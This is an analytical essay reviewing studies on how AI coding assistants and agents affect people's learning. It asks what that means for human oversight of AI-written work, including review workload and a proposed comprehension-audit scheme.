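Journalists and forum commenters mostly took the trial as a warning about junior developers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* called the participants "junior engineers" and quoted a commenter on the forum Hacker News who wondered whether juniors would ever learn to work well alone. In a short Hacker News thread on Anthropic's blog post, one person praised the company's transparency. Another doubted that "AI native" juniors would transform workplaces, because using AI well seems to require expertise that people don't build when they rely on it. A programmer with 25 years' experience objected that people keep learning after they stop being beginners.

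The last comment fits the trial better than the talk about juniors does, because many of the participants were experienced programmers, and the AI group learned less about one library that was new to them. Tom Smykowski, a writer whom InfoQ also quotes, likewise said that the trial is about learning things that are new to you, not about programmers in general.

Some reports got details wrong. InfoQ's opening contrasts people who asked conceptual questions, with scores of "65% or higher", with people who delegated the coding, which makes it look as though asking only conceptual questions worked best. That group averaged 65%, the lowest of the three high-scoring patterns, and people in the two higher groups had the assistant write code and explain it. ITPro's *‘Not a shortcut to competence’* says there were 51 participants, perhaps because 51 people uploaded recordings. It also reports that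 AI users scored from below 45% to just under 60% and that those without AI all scored higher. These figures look like averages for people with different amounts of experience, since individual scores with and without AI overlapped a lot.

A more serious mistake is to report the trial as evidence that programmers are losing skills, since the engineers in it had no knowledge of Trio to lose. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, first published in June 2026, refers in its subheading to AI degrading the abilities of "physicians and software engineers". In the same article, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, describes the result more accurately when he says that people can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves. The AI group finished more of the work but knew less afterwards than the control group,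 which a manager could not have learned from the finished code alone.

### Better models and coding agents

Goedecke is puzzled that Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o when Anthropic had much better models, and wonders whether a stronger assistant would have given people fewer problems. It probably would have, but they might not have learned more as a result. People using GPT-4o already had few errors to fix, and if people learn from errors, they would learn less with a model that left them none. But a better model might also explain Trio more clearly to people who ask. The choice of model is a good reason to doubt that the effect would be the same size today, but it is hard to guess whether it would be larger or smaller.

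Many programmers have also moved from chat assistants to coding agents, which edit and run code themselves. In its post on the trial, Anthropic predicted that agents would affect skill development more than the chat assistant had. In the closest test so far, Balepur and colleagues gave computer science students either an agent or a chatbot limited to short code snippets, both running on GPT-4.1.

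The students had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. The agent proposed edits, which they could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button and another way to win, and this time everyone had only the restricted chatbot. The researchers did not tell them about the questions or the second task in advance.

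Agent users built the first game faster and more accurately, but understood it less well. They got about 67% right, averaged over the four types of question, compared with 84% for chatbot users.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and functions are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
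| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap between the groups was in recognising one's own code, which matters little for oversight because a reviewer can open the file. The groups scored about the same on working out what a change would do, which is much closer to reviewing. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, but scores of about 75% left room for a difference. The gap in identifying a snippet's purpose is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a snippet is for is unlikely to notice that it does something else.

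On the second task, the two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. The overall difference was 4 points in favour of agent users, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. The separate estimates of the gain and the loss are less reliable than the overall difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign how well students understood their code.

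Reviewing the agent's work did not fully make up for not writing the code. Students who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, and those who accepted them just by typing their next request averaged 62%. Even the first group did worse than the average chatbot user. This is weak evidence, because only seven students ever reviewed file by file and they knew slightly more to begin with. But it bears directly on the premise that people learn by doing the work themselves, because supervisors would review work instead of doing it.

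The agent also hid differences in ability. Students who knew more about web development built better games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone did well with the agent. The students seem to have judged their own understanding fairly well, since their ratings of it tracked their scores. Agent users reported understanding their code less, but they still preferred the agent.

Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding one's own code from learning a skill that carries over to other work. Learning how Trio handles errors helps with any Trio program, while knowing which function draws the board helps with only one game. An experienced JavaScript programmer who has no idea what an agent wrote yesterday can read the code and find out, but someone who never learned JavaScript can't. The experiment therefore doesn't test Anthropic's prediction about skill development. It also compared the agent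 with a chatbot far more restrictive than the Trio trial's assistant, which wrote whole solutions.

### Experienced workers and other fields

For skills that people already have, Scientific American cites the colonoscopy study. It followed specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They were given an AI system that flags adenomas in real time, but had it only on some days. Their detection rate without it fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

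As a before-and-after comparison, the study can't rule out that something else changed over the same months, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. One of its authors, Yuichi Mori, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised thousands of times. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That would also be bad for oversight, but it may be easier to get people to pay attention than to retrain them.

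A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describes what looks more like lost skill. It followed accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than a decade. When their employer took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Experiments in other fields have found that AI assistance can either harm or help learning. Fan describes trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved people's immediate results but lowered their later performance without it. The effect (a Cohen's d of about 0.42) was smaller than in the Trio trial and was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and the participants improved by almost one standard deviation. They did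 the task themselves, which may be why they learned so much, but Fan points out that no trial in the review randomized how much of the thinking people did.

Fan also cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their results fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. This is what one would expect if students were having ChatGPT do their practice for them, but the study is observational. Fan concludes that no finding so far supports a claim in either direction about whole populations.

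### Does working faster make up for learning less?

Someone who learns less from each task might still learn as much overall by doing more tasks. Goedecke makes this argument with the example of a programmer who learns 75% as much per task with AI. If $r$ is the share learned per task and $n$ is how many times as many tasks the programmer completes, total learning breaks even when

$$n = \frac{1}{r} = \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 1.33.$$

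The programmer in Goedecke's example needs to do a third more tasks in the same time, so each one has to take a quarter less time. The trial's averages of 23 and 25 minutes would allow only about 9% more tasks. Outside the trial, the gains may be larger. In a survey by Anthropic, its staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive, mostly by letting them produce more. That would exceed the required third. However, one of their most common uses of Claude was fixing code errors, which may be the work that teaches debugging.

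The trial doesn't show what $r$ is. The AI group averaged roughly 50% on the quiz and the control group roughly 65%, a ratio of 0.77, but most participants knew asyncio and would have got some questions right before they started. If they would have scored 20%, the AI group gained 30 points and the control group 45, so the AI group would need to do 50% more tasks to catch up.

The calculation also assumes that learning adds up from one task to the next. Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working through a codebase slowly by hand, and expects faster engineers to learn more broadly but less deeply. Broad knowledge could help a supervisor see how a change in one part of a system affects another. But a programmer could delegate ten Trio programs to an AI and still not know what a missing "await" does.

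Goedecke also argues that engineers are paid to ship working code, not to learn. If AI makes them much faster, those who avoid it become worse at their jobs even if they learn more. He accepts that engineers who use AI may lose skills, and suggests a remedy from medicine, where doctors set time aside for courses. Engineers might need to spend 20% of their time studying their codebases. They would then have to work 1.25 times as fast in the remaining time to deliver as much as before, which seems achievable if the productivity estimates are even roughly right.

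This is a good answer to the claim that AI must leave engineers less skilled, but someone has to pay for the study time. Gan and Gan's model suggests that employers will be least willing to pay for it when the automated checks work well. Study time also helps only people who have a job. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, and that managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) objects that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors. A shortage of senior engineers would weaken oversight even if AI assistance did no harm to learning.

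### Is skill what limits oversight?

A supervisor with every skill the Trio quiz tests may still not have time to use them. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein's figures by department range from 12 hours of reading a week in marketing and communications to 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of the output.

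These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is optimistic for code. They also count everything the agents write, much of which people probably don't need to read. Even so, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and in some cases by having agents review other agents' work.

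Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They cite the Trio trial's findings as part of the problem, but their own evidence is about reviewers' attention. In open-source AI projects on GitHub, human reviewers' comments per line of code fell between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, to 36% of the earlier level for code with traces of AI use and to 46% for other code.

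Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying the two figures suggests that reviewers made between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments per contributor as before. The calculation is rough because the figures cover different sets of code, but it is consistent with reviewers doing about as much work as before, spread over far more lines, without having become less skilled.

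Skill still seems to affect what people get from agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users who appeared to be novices at the task achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Verified success means that the user achieved the goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

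Most of the benefit came from getting past the novice stage, and the Trio participants were novices. Having a coding job mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for others. This suggests that understanding the problem matters more than knowing how to code, though Anthropic's definition of a beginner includes a senior engineer asking a first question about a new programming language.

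Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which weakens the comparison. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so users may have looked more expert when a session was going well. A successful session was also not necessarily well overseen, since it can pass its tests and still leave behind a flaw nobody noticed.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to check directly whether people understand the AI-written work they approve. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering at an AI company and question the people responsible at short notice. These people would have to explain its design, how it behaves and how it fails without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until they could. Sampling would keep the cost down. If a share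 $f$ of contributions would fail, the chance that $k$ random audits catch at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k,$$

so 17 audits would be 99% likely to expose a failure rate of 25%. At a failure rate of 5%, it would take 90.

No company has tried such an audit yet. It would test whether people understand a particular piece of work, as Balepur and colleagues did, but people who never learned the underlying skills would struggle to pass. It would not require reading every line, so it is a more realistic standard than full review for an engineer with 424 hours of output a week. But Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to have the qualifications of subject experts and to judge the answers from their own understanding, so a shortage of engineers who can explain AI-written code would also mean a shortage of auditors.
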